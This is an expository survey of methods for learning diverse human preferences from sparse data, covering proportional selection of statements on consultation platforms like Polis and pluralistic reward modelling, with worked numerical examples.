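When someone has given few answers, a good prediction relies heavily on how most people answer. Suppose 95% of people pick secular responses 80% of the time, and the other 5% pick them 20% of the time. If a newcomer keeps picking religious responses, a good prediction of their next pick will still favor the secular response at first.

| Religious picks so far | Chance that the newcomer is in the small group | Predicted chance of a secular pick next |
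|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 77% |
| 1 | 17% | 70% |
| 2 | 46% | 53% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% |
| 4 | 93% | 24% |

Even when a person's first two picks are both religious, the model still predicts that the next will be secular. On a site like Chatbot Arena, where people typically cast only a few votes, the model would keep predicting the majority's preferences for most members of the small group. These predictions are correct on average, because most people who start with two religious picks belong to the majority, but they are wrong about the small group. A developer who counted predicted preferences as votes would underestimate how sure the people in that group are.

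A range of plausible weights is safer than a single estimate. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) calculates such ranges from a person's comparisons. In simulations, its 90% ranges contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But the simulated people came from the distribution that the method assumes, so the test doesn't show how accurate the ranges are for people who don't fit that distribution.

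Many fitting methods also introduce bias, because they penalise complicated tables to suppress noise. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, correct for this bias after fitting and then calculate margins of error for one person's ranking. Their theory assumes that everyone answers at broadly similar rates, which isn't true of public platforms.

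If the model has not learned a separate pattern for the small group, more answers from its members can't fully correct its predictions for them. Suppose PAL learned two prototypes that score religious content at −0.8 and −0.2. Every mixture of them lies between those values, so the closest PAL can get to someone who scores it at +0.6 is −0.2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for people who fall outside the range of its prototypes.

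Training can easily leave such a group out. Suppose a new prototype for 2% of people would cut their average penalty by 0.5, which lowers the overall average by 0.01. Using that prototype to refine predictions for the other 98% might cut their average penalty by only 0.02, but this lowers the overall average by almost 0.02, so training would use the prototype for the majority. A developer can notice this by checking accuracy separately for different groups, but only with enough answers from each.

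### Choosing the most informative questions

A developer can choose the prompts whose answers would be most informative instead of assigning them at random. Statisticians call this an optimal design when the choice is made before any answers arrive. It suits visitors who answer once and leave, because the developer doesn't have to wait for their replies before choosing prompts.

In the linear model, each comparison has a feature difference q, and the matrix V = Σqqᵀ measures the information from a set of comparisons. A D-optimal design makes the determinant of V as large as possible, which shrinks the region of plausible preference weights. Suppose there are two features and the developer has money for two comparisons. The first has q = (1, 0), and the second could have either q = (0.9, 0.1) or q = (0, 0.5). The determinants are 0.01 and 0.25, so the plausible region is one-fifth as large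 with (0, 0.5) as with (0.9, 0.1). The responses in the (0, 0.5) comparison differ less overall, but they differ more on the second feature, which the first comparison didn't test.

Labellers can also rank several responses at once, but this creates far more possible questions. A hundred responses make 4,950 pairs but 3.9 million sets of four. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) make the search manageable by examining only a random sample of sets at each step. On one dataset of language-model responses, their designs cut the number of rankings needed by a factor of about ten. However, they assume that everyone has the same preferences, so their method finds the best questions for learning one set of weights, not for learning how people differ.

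No selection method can reveal a disagreement that the available responses don't show. Zhang and colleagues looked at sets of four responses to everyday prompts, which models had generated in the usual way. On average, 15% of the sets included a response reflecting traditional values, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. When they asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They then had a language model pick the responses that best matched a given value, and fine-tuned other models on its picks. With the usual responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the originals about half the time, no better than chance. With the diverse responses, they did so 70–90% of the time.

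A developer can choose people as well as questions. Some methods select annotators to add variety to the judgments, and others choose the respondent and the question together. On consultation platforms, adaptively routing statements to voters can also guarantee a proportional result.

### Human labels where AI predictions go wrong

A language model can read a description of a person and predict which response they would prefer. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use such predictions for most comparisons and collect a limited number of human labels for the rest. They call their method Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA).

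Every person i faces the same M prompts, each with two responses. Let p̂ᵢⱼ be the AI's predicted probability that the person picks the first response to prompt j, and Yᵢⱼ their true choice, 1 or 0. Asking the person replaces the prediction with the truth. The quality of the labels for person i is

$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\text{ not asked}} \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_{ij}-Y_{ij})^2\big],$$

and the method chooses whom to ask about what in order to maximise

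$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}.$$

The weights wᵢ let a developer favour a chosen group, and ε is a small constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. With ρ = 1, J is a weighted average of label quality. With a lower ρ, improvements count for more when a person's labels are poor. With ρ = −5, for example, the same improvement counts about 2.4 times as much for someone whose label quality is 0.75 as for someone whose label quality is 0.95.

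Nobody knows the AI's true errors in advance, so WAPA estimates them from the average prediction m of three stronger models. The estimated error is

$$s_{ij} = m(1-\hat p_{ij})^2 + (1-m)\,\hat p_{ij}^2.$$

If the AI predicts 0.9 and the stronger models average 0.3, the error is 0.57. If both say 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both say 0.9, it is 0.09. A confident prediction that the stronger models reject therefore has a better claim to a human label than one that is merely uncertain. The gain from asking is roughly

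$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times w_i\times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

WAPA selects the label with the largest gain, updates that person's U, and repeats until the budget runs out. Choosing one label at a time finds the best possible selection for the estimated errors, because each label changes only one person's U and each further label for that person brings no more gain than the last.

Ding and colleagues simulated the whole process offline. Their main experiments used synthetic personas whose preferences were already in the dataset, so "asking" meant uncovering a stored label. The following results show how human labels for 20% of comparisons affected label quality for the personas in one collection, based on Africa. A score of 100 is perfect, and everyone has equal weight.

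| How the labels were chosen | Average quality | Quality for the worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
| Where the AI was least certain | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| WAPA | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| With the true labels known in advance | 96.8 | 94.6 |

The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on the mixed labels, with extra weight for a randomly chosen tenth of personas and ρ = −5. In four collections, using human labels for the 20% of comparisons chosen by WAPA recovered 75–86% of the improvement in average prediction quality from replacing all the AI labels with true ones. Choosing by the AI's uncertainty recovered 40–49%, and WAPA's closest rival recovered 50–59%. These percentages make the benefit look larger than it is. WAPA's lead over that rival was only 0.3 to 0.5 points of prediction quality, so replacing all the AI labels can't improve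 quality by more than a few points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the AI's mistakes rather than from the welfare weights. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 improved label quality for the worst-served tenth by less than 0.3 points. In the two collections where the researchers compared four settings of the weights and ρ, the choice of setting changed each measure of the fine-tuned model's quality by at most 0.13 points.

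Real people would be harder to work with than personas. The method limits the total number of labels but not the number per person, so it could assign dozens of questions to someone willing to answer only three. A per-person cap would be easy to add but would make the labels less well targeted. People may also tire or refuse to answer, which can't happen with stored labels, and their preferences may be harder for other models to predict than synthetic ones.

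### What selection for average accuracy misses

In the table for the African personas, asking where the AI was least certain raised average quality 1.2 points above random selection, but it helped the worst-served tenth barely more than random selection did. The AI may be confidently wrong about those personas, in which case selecting for uncertainty would miss them.

WAPA has the same weakness if all the models share a misconception. Suppose members of a small community pick the second response 90% of the time, but the AI gives the first response a probability of 0.9 and the stronger models give it 0.85 on average. The AI's true error is 0.73, but the estimated error is only 0.13. The label therefore goes to someone else's comparison, where the AI is only uncertain and the estimated error is 0.25. Lowering ρ doesn't help, because the community's estimated quality is also high.

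Setting aside some labels for random checks would expose the problem. If 600 labels come from randomly chosen people and prompts, about 30 will be from a group that makes up 5% of the population. That is enough to notice if the AI is right 40% of the time for them and 80% for everyone else.

Selection can also neglect a group when labels help predict other people's answers, as they do in PAL. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100, and the prediction error for each group is one over the square root of the number of labels from that group. The developer can allocate 1,000 labels in these ways.

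| Labels from the large and small groups | Error for the large group | Error for the small group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100, in proportion to size | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 812 and 188, lowest average error | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.039 |
| 500 and 500, equal errors | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Minimising average error gives the small group nearly twice its proportional share of labels, but its error is still twice the larger group's. If the small group is also harder to predict, with twice the error for any given number of labels, minimising average error leaves its error 3.3 times the larger group's. Weighting the small group's members more heavily in training can't replace the missing answers.

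Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average label quality can leave a group below a minimum standard even when the budget was large enough to meet every group's standard. They also prove that some set of group weights would have avoided this. Finding those weights requires knowing how well the AI predicts each group's judgments, so random checks are still needed.

Uneven AI accuracy also distorts how large each group appears. Suppose 60% of people prefer secular responses and 40% religious ones, and the AI is right about 90% of the first group but only 60% of the second. It then predicts a split of 70 to 30. Replacing a random 20% of the predictions with human answers brings the split only to 68 to 32. It is better to use those answers to measure the AI's error, which is ten points here, and subtract it from the prediction. This requires that the answers be chosen at random or with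 known probabilities, because choosing the ones where the AI was furthest off would exaggerate its error. In this example, the corrected estimate is hardly more precise than one based on the human answers alone.

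## Selecting a proportional set of statements from sparse votes

A consultation platform such as Polis has to choose k of its participants' m statements to form a short list that represents everyone who took part. It doesn't have to predict every missing vote to do this. Each of the n participants approves or rejects only t statements, usually a small fraction of m.

Even with complete votes, a list of the most approved statements can leave out 49% of people. Suppose 100 people vote on 20 statements about ride-sharing, and the five most approved make the list. Fifty-one people approve only the ten statements that favour the new services, and the other 49 approve only the ten that favour taxi drivers. All five places then go to statements that favour the new services. If two of the 51 changed sides, all five would go to statements that favour taxi drivers.

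### How much a group can claim

With five places (k) for 100 people (n), a group of 20 (n/k) is large enough to claim one place. A list satisfies justified representation (JR) if every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement includes someone who approves a statement on the list. The list of the five most-approved statements fails this test because the 49 people all approve the same ten statements, but none of them approves any statement on the list.

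JR is a weak requirement, since a single taxi statement would satisfy it. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires more for larger groups. For any whole number ℓ up to k, if at least ℓn/k people all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ statements on the list. The 49 exceed the 40 people needed for ℓ = 2, so they can claim two places. The guarantee extends beyond one member because the rule also applies to every subgroup of 40. At most 39 of the 49 can therefore approve fewer than two statements on the list.

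Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, point out that EJR gives no claim to groups whose members agree on too few statements. Suppose half of the people approve P and R, the other half approve Q and R, and the list has two places. The list {P, Q} passes EJR because no two statements have everyone's approval, even though it omits R, which everyone approves. Brill and Peters' stronger test, EJR+, gives a claim to any group of ℓn/k people who all approve at least one missing statement, so {P, Q} fails and {P, R} passes.

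EJR+ is also easy to check. For each statement left off the list and each ℓ from 1 to k, we count the people who approve that statement but approve fewer than ℓ statements on the list. The list satisfies EJR+ exactly when every count is below ℓn/k. With 197 statements and five places, this takes 960 counts. No known method for checking EJR itself stays fast in large elections.

### Proportional approval voting

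Proportional approval voting (PAV) scores every possible list of statements. A person who approves j statements on a list adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j to its score, so their first approved statement counts fully, their second counts half, and so on. The scores in the ride-sharing example are as follows.

| Ride-sharing statements | Taxi statements | PAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 116.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 155.3 |
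| 3 | 2 | 167.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 166.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 153.1 |
| 0 | 5 | 111.9 |

The best list has three ride-sharing statements and two taxi statements. Replacing the second taxi statement with a fourth ride-sharing statement would add a quarter of a point for each of 51 people but subtract half a point for each of 49.

Scoring every list soon becomes impractical, since 197 statements make 2.3 billion lists of five. Local search is faster. It starts with any list and swaps one statement for another whenever the swap raises the score by at least n/k². *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (Connor, 2026) uses the fact that any list that fails EJR+ has such a swap, so a list with no such swaps left must pass. The score can't exceed n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), so the search ends after at most k²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) swaps, which is 57 for five places.

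In the example, the threshold is four points. The search starts with five ride-sharing statements. The first swap gains 38.8 points and the second gains 11.7. A third would lose 0.7, so the search stops with three ride-sharing statements and two others.

### Questions fixed in advance

A platform can find the most approved statements by counting the votes on each statement separately. To use PAV, it needs each person's votes on different statements together, as it did when estimating how preferences vary, because the value of a new statement to someone depends on what else that person approves.

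A case with three popular statements shows how demanding this can be. Suppose the list has two places and people approve only statements A, B and C. Half of the people approve the same two statements, and the other half approve only the third. Each statement has 50% approval, regardless of which one is the third. The list must include the third statement, or half of the people will have no statement they approve. Only people who vote on at least two of the three can reveal which one it is.

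If the platform fixes the questions in advance and gives each person 20 random statements out of 197, about 2.8% of people will see at least two of the three. A thousand participants would be plenty. With 10,000 statements, only about one person in 88,000 would see at least two. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements, m, so the number of participants must too.

Adaptive elicitation avoids this. Showing each of the 10,000 statements to one person takes 500 people, and repeating this a few times will find the three popular statements. The platform then shows all three to the next person, whose answers resolve the remaining uncertainty.

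Halpern and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, questions fixed in advance require on the order of m¹¹ ballots, where m is the number of statements and a ballot is one person's votes on a small set of them. The requirement grows this quickly when a ballot helps only if it contains a particular 11 statements. A random selection of 20 statements from 197 contains a given 11 about once in two trillion tries. Nobody would expect the structure of votes in a real consultation to be so hard to detect, but no fixed scheme of questions can provide a guarantee for every electorate with a practical number of ballots.

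### Showing each person the provisional list

Halpern and colleagues' adaptive algorithm runs the local search for PAV on samples of people.

1. Start with any k statements as a provisional list.
2. Make ballots that each contain the whole provisional list and t − k other statements, so that together they cover everything. With 197 statements, five places and 20 votes per person, 13 ballots are enough.
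3. Show each ballot to a random sample of people.
4. Estimate how much each possible swap would raise the PAV score.
5. If the best swap has a large enough estimated gain, make it and return to step 2 with new people. Otherwise stop.

Every ballot includes the provisional list because the platform needs votes on those statements to calculate the effect of a swap. In the ride-sharing example, suppose a taxi statement replaces one of the five listed statements. Someone who approves all five listed statements but not the taxi statement loses 0.2 points, and someone who approves only the taxi statement gains a full point. If 49% of the sample are in the taxi group and 51% are in the other, the average gain is 0.49 × 1 − 0.51 × 0.2 = 0.388 per person, which is the 38.8 points for 100 people.

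The amount of data this takes is the product of three quantities. A gain of n/k² is only 1/k² per person, and measuring something that small takes on the order of k⁴ people per ballot, times log m to guard against a lucky result for one of the many statements. The number of ballots in each round grows with m. And there can be on the order of k² log k rounds. Altogether the bound is of order

$$m\,k^6 \log k \,\log m.$$

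Doubling the number of statements therefore slightly more than doubles the bound, while doubling the number of places multiplies it by more than 64. Under the m¹¹ bound for fixed questions, doubling the number of statements multiplies the requirement by 2,048.

Brill and Peters reduce the factor k⁶ to k⁴ with a method that never removes a statement. It starts with ℓ = k and works down to 1. At each value of ℓ, it adds any statement that has at least ℓn/k supporters who each approve fewer than ℓ statements already on the list. In the ride-sharing example, it adds nothing until ℓ = 2, when a statement needs 40 such supporters. It then adds two statements from each side and leaves the fifth place free. Since it adds at most k statements, it needs far fewer rounds than a search that may swap dozens of times. Its result also satisfies EJR+, whereas Halpern and colleagues guarantee only EJR.

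### Billions of voters in theory, hundreds in simulation

To select five of 197 statements with 20 votes per person and a 5% risk of failure, Halpern and colleagues' main theorem requires more than 4 billion voters. The published data from Taiwan's ride-sharing discussion, which had 197 statements, include 1,921 participants. A relaxed guarantee that protects only somewhat larger groups lowers the requirement to tens of millions, a reduction by a factor of order k³, or about 125 here, where k is the number of statements selected. Brill and Peters' formula gives a requirement of about 71,000 people for each of 57 ballots in the same case, or 4 million in all.

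Some of this difficulty comes from caution in the proofs, but not all of it. If a single round divided Taiwan's 1,921 participants equally among its 13 ballots, each ballot would get about 148 answers. In the ride-sharing example, the standard error of an estimated gain would then be about 0.05 per person, which is larger than the 0.04 threshold for a swap. With almost a thousand possible swaps, a few would pass the threshold by chance alone.

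Simulations went much better than the theorem suggests. On 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters, an improved version of Halpern and colleagues' algorithm chose a list that met the proportionality test in 83% of cases. One likely reason is that the theorem has to cover swaps whose gains are barely large enough to matter, while the swaps that matter most in practice tend to have much larger gains.

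There are two reasons to be careful with the 83%. Real participants had left most votes blank, so Halpern and colleagues filled them in by matrix factorization, a low-rank method, and treated the completed table as the truth. Votes filled in this way are more regular than real ones, and the process may have erased a small group with unusual views before the algorithm ran. The test may also be easy to pass. Brill and Peters cite experiments on simulated elections in which even randomly chosen lists sometimes satisfied EJR. Comparing the 83% with the pass rate of random lists on the same 13 datasets would make it easier to interpret.

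A platform that has finished collecting votes can't use an adaptive method. For this case, *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) studies whether a given list is representative for every way of filling in the missing votes, or for at least one. When each person has voted on 5% of the statements, most lists will probably be representative for some ways of filling them in and not for others.

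### Reaching as many people as possible

A list can also aim for coverage, which is the share of people who approve at least one statement on it. Coverage and proportionality can conflict. Suppose 60 out of 100 people agree on everything, and the rest form four groups of ten, each with a different favourite statement. With five places, one statement for the 60 and one for each small group covers everybody. But under EJR the 60 are entitled to three places, and a group of ten is too small to be entitled to any.

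*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap between fixed and adaptive questions for coverage. Fixed questions need on the order of m² votes, while adaptive ones need roughly m. The paper's simplest method adds one statement at a time, choosing the one that seems to have the most support among people who approve of none of the statements already chosen. With complete votes, this covers at least 63% as many people as the best possible list. With 1,000 statements, eight places and 20 votes per person, the paper's bound requires 432,920 votes to guarantee 85% of that ratio with a 5% risk of failure. That is about 22,000 people, which a large national consultation might recruit. A more flexible method, which can also enforce quotas on the kinds of statement chosen, needs 952 billion votes under the same bound.

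Both methods were tested on 18 Polis datasets, also with the missing votes filled in, and on 100 synthetic datasets. The list held eight statements, and average coverage was about 80% with complete votes.

| Votes available | Coverage, relative to complete and correct votes |
|---|---|
| About 20 per person, all correct | 85–95% |
| Complete, but 10% of answers wrong | 95–97% |
| About 20 per person, 10% wrong | 70–80% |
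| About 100 per person, 10% wrong | 85–95% |

Wrong answers do little harm when everyone votes on every statement, but much more when votes are sparse. Repeated survey questions suggest an error rate of about 15%, so 10% is not a pessimistic assumption. However, approving a one-line statement is probably easier than choosing between two candidates.

On the Polis data, the crude rule of taking the eight most approved statements covered slightly more people on average than the list from local search for PAV. Neither rule aims at coverage, so this isn't evidence against PAV as a route to proportionality. The result does suggest that these discussions weren't split into two camps of 51 and 49 with nothing in common. When many people in both camps approve the same statements, the most approved statements cover people in both.

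### Full ballots from fewer people

All of these methods assume that nobody can vote on everything. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, instead asks how many randomly chosen people are needed if each of them votes on every statement. On the order of k⁴ log m people, apart from smaller factors, are enough to find a list of k statements that satisfies EJR+ with high probability. Some electorates require at least k³ people even for JR. The number of people needed grows only logarithmically with the number of statements m, while sparse ballots always need a number of people at least proportional to m, since somebody has to read each statement.

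The choice between a paid panel and an adaptive scheme on an open website depends on reading time. At ten seconds per statement, reading 197 statements takes 33 minutes, so a platform could pay a random panel to read them all. Reading ten thousand would take 28 hours. For a few hundred short statements, I expect a paid panel to work better, because the panel is a random sample and every member votes on every statement.

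### When a few votes per person are enough

The worst cases depend on electorates with no particular structure. In *Proportionality from Low-Dimensional Approval Data*, Huang, Kehne and Yang (2026) look for kinds of structure that make a few votes per person enough, even when the list of statements is long.

One kind of electorate has only s types of people, and everyone of a type approves the same statements. At most s − 1 well-chosen statements are always enough to tell the types apart. With four types, a ballot can hold three of these marker statements and one new statement, and the answers show which types approve the new one. Huang and colleagues' algorithm reconstructs everyone's views from on the order of m log s ballots, each with s statements. But real people who share an outlook still differ on details and make mistakes, so four groups can easily produce dozens of answer patterns.

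Another kind is a line. Imagine that the ride-sharing statements run from the most permissive to the most restrictive, and that each person approves an unbroken stretch of them. Then votes on pairs of statements are enough. To check JR for a missing statement c, let v and w be the nearest listed statements on either side, and write N for the number of people who approve everything in the brackets. The number of people who approve c but nothing on the list is

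$$N(c) - N(c,v) - N(c,w) + N(v,w).$$

The last term would normally be the number of people who approve all three statements, which can't be determined from votes on two statements at a time. On a line, anyone who approves both v and w also approves c, so the number who approve v and w can be used instead. If the four numbers are 50, 30, 25 and 15, then 50 − 30 − 25 + 15 = 10 people have a complaint. On the order of m two-statement ballots are enough for EJR+ when the platform knows how the statements are arranged on the line, but fixed two-statement ballots require on the order of m² when it doesn't.

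Huang and colleagues also consider people who each approve at most q statements. Votes on pairs then guarantee JR only for groups q/2 times the usual size. When q is 2, that is just the usual size, but in the Polis data that Lindeboom and colleagues prepared, people approved about 9% of statements, or 18 out of 197. With q at 18, a group would have to be nine times the usual size, which is more than the whole population if five statements are selected.

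Opinions can rarely be placed on a single scale. *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) allows for d issues, with each person accepting a range of positions on every issue. People answer questions about thresholds, such as whether they would reject every project more focused on the economy than a given one. Each answer rules out many statements at once, so in a large enough electorate the average number of questions per person is of order d log(dk), however many statements there are. The method guesses a list, checks it against everyone's answers, and questions everyone in full if the check fails, so the final list always satisfies EJR+.

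With two issues and 100 statements to check against, the procedure can take 28 questions per person, nearly three times as many votes as the average participant cast in Taiwan. Somebody also has to place every statement correctly on every issue beforehand, and where a statement belongs may be what people disagree about.

### Waiting for objections

In Connor's method, the platform proposes a complete list instead of collecting individual votes. If the list underrepresents a large enough group, the platform learns of one missing statement that every member of the group approves. Under a slightly weaker test, which pools the statements the group's members approve, the platform can keep every statement it learns of this way. It then withdraws at most k lists, regardless of the number of people or statements.

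In the ride-sharing example, the first proposal has five ride-sharing statements, and the 49 object by naming a taxi statement. The second proposal includes that statement, and they object again by naming another. The third has two taxi statements and passes. For EJR+, keeping everything doesn't always work, but replacing a random statement on the list with the named one does. With five places, this takes at most 57 rejections on average.

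These low numbers count proposals but leave out the effort of finding objections. Before each objection, someone has to notice that a large enough group agrees on a missing statement. Connor assumes a truthful source that always finds such a group if one exists, for example an auditor with access to hidden ballots. Without an auditor, only well-organised groups would object.

### What early voters decide for later ones

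When questions depend on earlier votes, the order in which people arrive matters. Halpern and colleagues' guarantee requires a random sample for each ballot, but people reach an open website when they hear about it. Suppose taxi drivers make up 25% of all participants but work during the day, so they are only 5% of the first thousand. Their favourite statement deserves one of five places but gets little support in the early votes. The algorithm with the full guarantee would test it again after every swap. A platform with two thousand participants has too few people to do that, and if it mostly shows statements that did well early, most drivers will never see their favourite.

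Reserving a few places on every ballot for random statements is a useful safeguard. If three of the 15 places outside the provisional list go to random statements, each of the other 192 statements gets about 31 votes from 2,000 people. That is enough to distinguish 25% support from 5%, provided the platform also looks at how support changes over time. The random places use only a fifth of the votes that could have gone to close contests.

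The same dependence on order lets early voters manipulate the result. A campaign that sends its supporters in the first hour can keep rival statements off later ballots, whereas if the questions were fixed, it wouldn't matter when those supporters voted. Waiting for each round of answers also slows the process, because paid labellers who could all have worked on the same afternoon must take turns.

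Participants on Polis keep adding statements while others vote, so late statements get fewer votes. With 2,000 participants and 15 open places per ballot, a statement present from the beginning gets about 156 votes if the platform spreads them evenly. One added after 1,800 people have left gets about 16. If its true support is 20%, the standard error is ten percentage points instead of three, which is too large to determine whether it deserves a place.

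Showing the late statement to all 200 remaining people would fix the estimate, but a ballot has room for only 15 such statements, and the votes would still come only from people who arrived late. Closing submissions before the main round of voting treats all statements alike, but it excludes ideas that people have only after reading what others wrote. If a platform can reach its earlier participants again, inviting a random sample of them back to vote on the new statements is better.

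## Training models that reflect the split of opinion

A list of ten statements can represent two groups proportionally, for example by giving six places to one and four to the other. A model answering one question has only one place to fill, so proportionality has to take a different form. A developer can train several reward models, vary the answer across conversations, show a few responses at once, or give different users different answers, and each approach needs different data.

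| Approach | What the developer gets | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise calibration | Several reward models whose weights match the split of votes | Votes from several people on the same pair; no identifiers |
| Population-proportional alignment | One policy that gives each response a share of the answers | Accurate win rates between responses; no identifiers |
| Response sets chosen from moments | A short menu with something good for each person | Linked answers from the same person |
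| Groupwise learning | A policy that depends on the user's groups | One vote per person, plus the groups of every labeller and user |

Only the first two aim for shares that match the size of each camp, while the other two try to make sure nobody does badly.

### Several reward models in place of one

When people split 60–40 in favour of a secular response to grief, training on a single reward model pushes the policy towards giving it every time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose learning several reward models instead, each with a weight. If model j has weight wⱼ and score rⱼ, the ensemble's predicted share of people who prefer response y to y′ on prompt x is the total weight of the models that score y higher:

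$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big].$$

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared gap between this share and the true share averages at most ε over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model.

Two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 exactly match the split of opinion on the grief question. But they can only predict shares of 0, 40%, 60% or 100%, so they are off by at least ten points on a prompt where opinion splits 70–30. Better calibration takes more models, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of order 1/ε is enough, however many prompts there are.

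In a simple version of the argument, k people are drawn at random and each gets a reward model that matches their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, the share in the sample has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most ten percentage points. At least one draw must do as well as the average, so an ensemble of 25 with an error this small exists. Finding one is hard because nobody can observe a person's complete preferences. Even with a single prompt and exact vote shares, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist.

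The training procedure therefore builds the ensemble greedily, one model at a time.

1. Train a reward model on the share of people who preferred each response, instead of on the majority's choice.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share.
3. Train another reward model to predict what is left over.
4. Add it to the ensemble, choose all the weights again to reduce the error, and return to step 2.

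On the grief question, the first model favours the secular response, so the ensemble predicts 100% support for it and the remainder is −0.4. This pushes the second model towards the religious response. Weighting the first model 0.6 and the second 0.4 then removes the error.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models from Llama 3 8B on each of four datasets. In one dataset, the votes came from models' scores rather than from people. With only two to four models, the ensembles matched the votes on new prompts better than is possible for any single model that always sides with one response. The improvement tapered off at around six models. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another, though less so on the smallest dataset, a set of summaries.

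That standard is easy to meet when predicting votes. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split by scoring the secular response 0.4 higher, and the experiment doesn't show that an ensemble predicts better. The standard makes more sense as a test of what training would produce, because a policy that only maximises the single score gives the secular response every time.

### What calibration needs from the votes

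Pairwise calibration works without a record of who cast which vote, but it requires an estimate of how evenly people split, and a few votes give only an imprecise one. If four people judge a pair on which the population splits 60–40, the observed share has a standard error of 24 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would then show an average squared error of 0.06 on such pairs.

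This noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's measured error, so in theory it doesn't affect how the ensembles compare, and one vote per pair would be enough if there were enough pairs. With embeddings of 4,000 features and eight reward models, Halpern and colleagues' bound requires about 12 billion pairs to guarantee that measured errors are within 0.1 of their expected values. This is a worst-case bound, and the experiments used only 3,000 to 263,000 pairs, but those pairs had an average of 3.5 to 10 votes each. In data like PRISM's, where each prompt went to one person, every vote would look unanimous. The same would happen in a dataset that publishes only the majority's choice, a common practice that is easy to change.

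A calibrated ensemble could include a reward model that almost everyone would find appalling. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can drop such outliers with a limited increase in error. For example, an outlier could be defined as a reward model that disagrees with people more than five times as often as the best possible one. If the ensemble starts out perfectly calibrated, these outliers hold at most a quarter of the weight, and dropping them adds at most 25 points to the typical error.

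This definition can classify a minority's reward model as an outlier. If 10% of people disagreed with the other 90% about every pair, the majority's reward model would disagree with a random person 10% of the time and the minority's 90% of the time. Dropping the minority's model would leave an ensemble that predicts unanimity on every pair. This case is extreme, since real minorities agree with everyone else about most things, but the rule still measures how unusual a view is, not whether it is harmful.

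The reward models also may not correspond to actual groups of people. Suppose all six rankings of a religious, a neutral and a secular response are equally common, so every pair splits 50–50. Two reward models with opposite rankings would then be perfectly calibrated. If both rank the neutral response second, a policy trained on either model would not give that response, even though a third of people like it best.

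### What win rates reveal about group sizes

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* addresses this problem of first choices. It aims for population-proportional alignment, in which the probability of each response reflects the share of people who like it best. The data are again anonymous comparisons, and the method first works out which shares are possible.

Suppose 50% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 30% in the order B, C, A, and 20% in the order C, B, A. If everyone answers according to their ranking, the win rates are as follows.

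| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | – | 80% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 20% | – | 20% |

People who like a response best vote for it in every comparison, so its first-choice share can't exceed its smallest win rate. A and B can therefore have at most 50% each, and C at most 20%. Since the shares add up to 100%, B must have at least 30%. The data can't determine the exact shares within those limits, because populations with different shares produce exactly the same table.

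| Population | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ABC, 30% BCA, 20% CBA | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 30% ABC, 20% ACB, 50% BCA | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% ABC, 20% BAC, 30% BCA, 20% CAB | 30% | 50% | 20% |

No number of further comparisons would show that B's true share is 30%. Asking each person to pick the best of the three would show it at once. When that isn't possible, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* sets each response's probability in proportion to its smallest win rate b:

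$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

In the example, the smallest win rates add up to 120%, so A and B each get 41.7% and C gets 16.7%. Every response then gets at least 83% (1/1.2) of its true share, whichever population is the real one. Standard RLHF would always give B, which wins 65% of its comparisons on average even though only 30% of people like it best.

The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. With m responses, no method that uses only win rates can guarantee every response more than 2/m of its share. If every pair splits 50–50, giving each response a probability of 1/m seems fair, but one of them might be the favourite of half the population, and it would then get only 2/m of its share. The rule always gives each response at least 2/m of its share, or one-fifth with ten responses, because the smallest win rates of any two responses can't add up to more than 100%.

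### Four axioms and a conflict with the majority

The rule satisfies four axioms, or conditions that a fair method should meet. Moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. If everyone prefers one response to another, the second never gets the higher probability. Each response gets at least some fixed fraction of its first-choice share, and that fraction depends on the population but is never zero. Finally, the rule limits what a group can gain by misreporting. If a share s of people like a response best, they can't push its probability above (1 + s)/2 by lying about the rest of their ranking.

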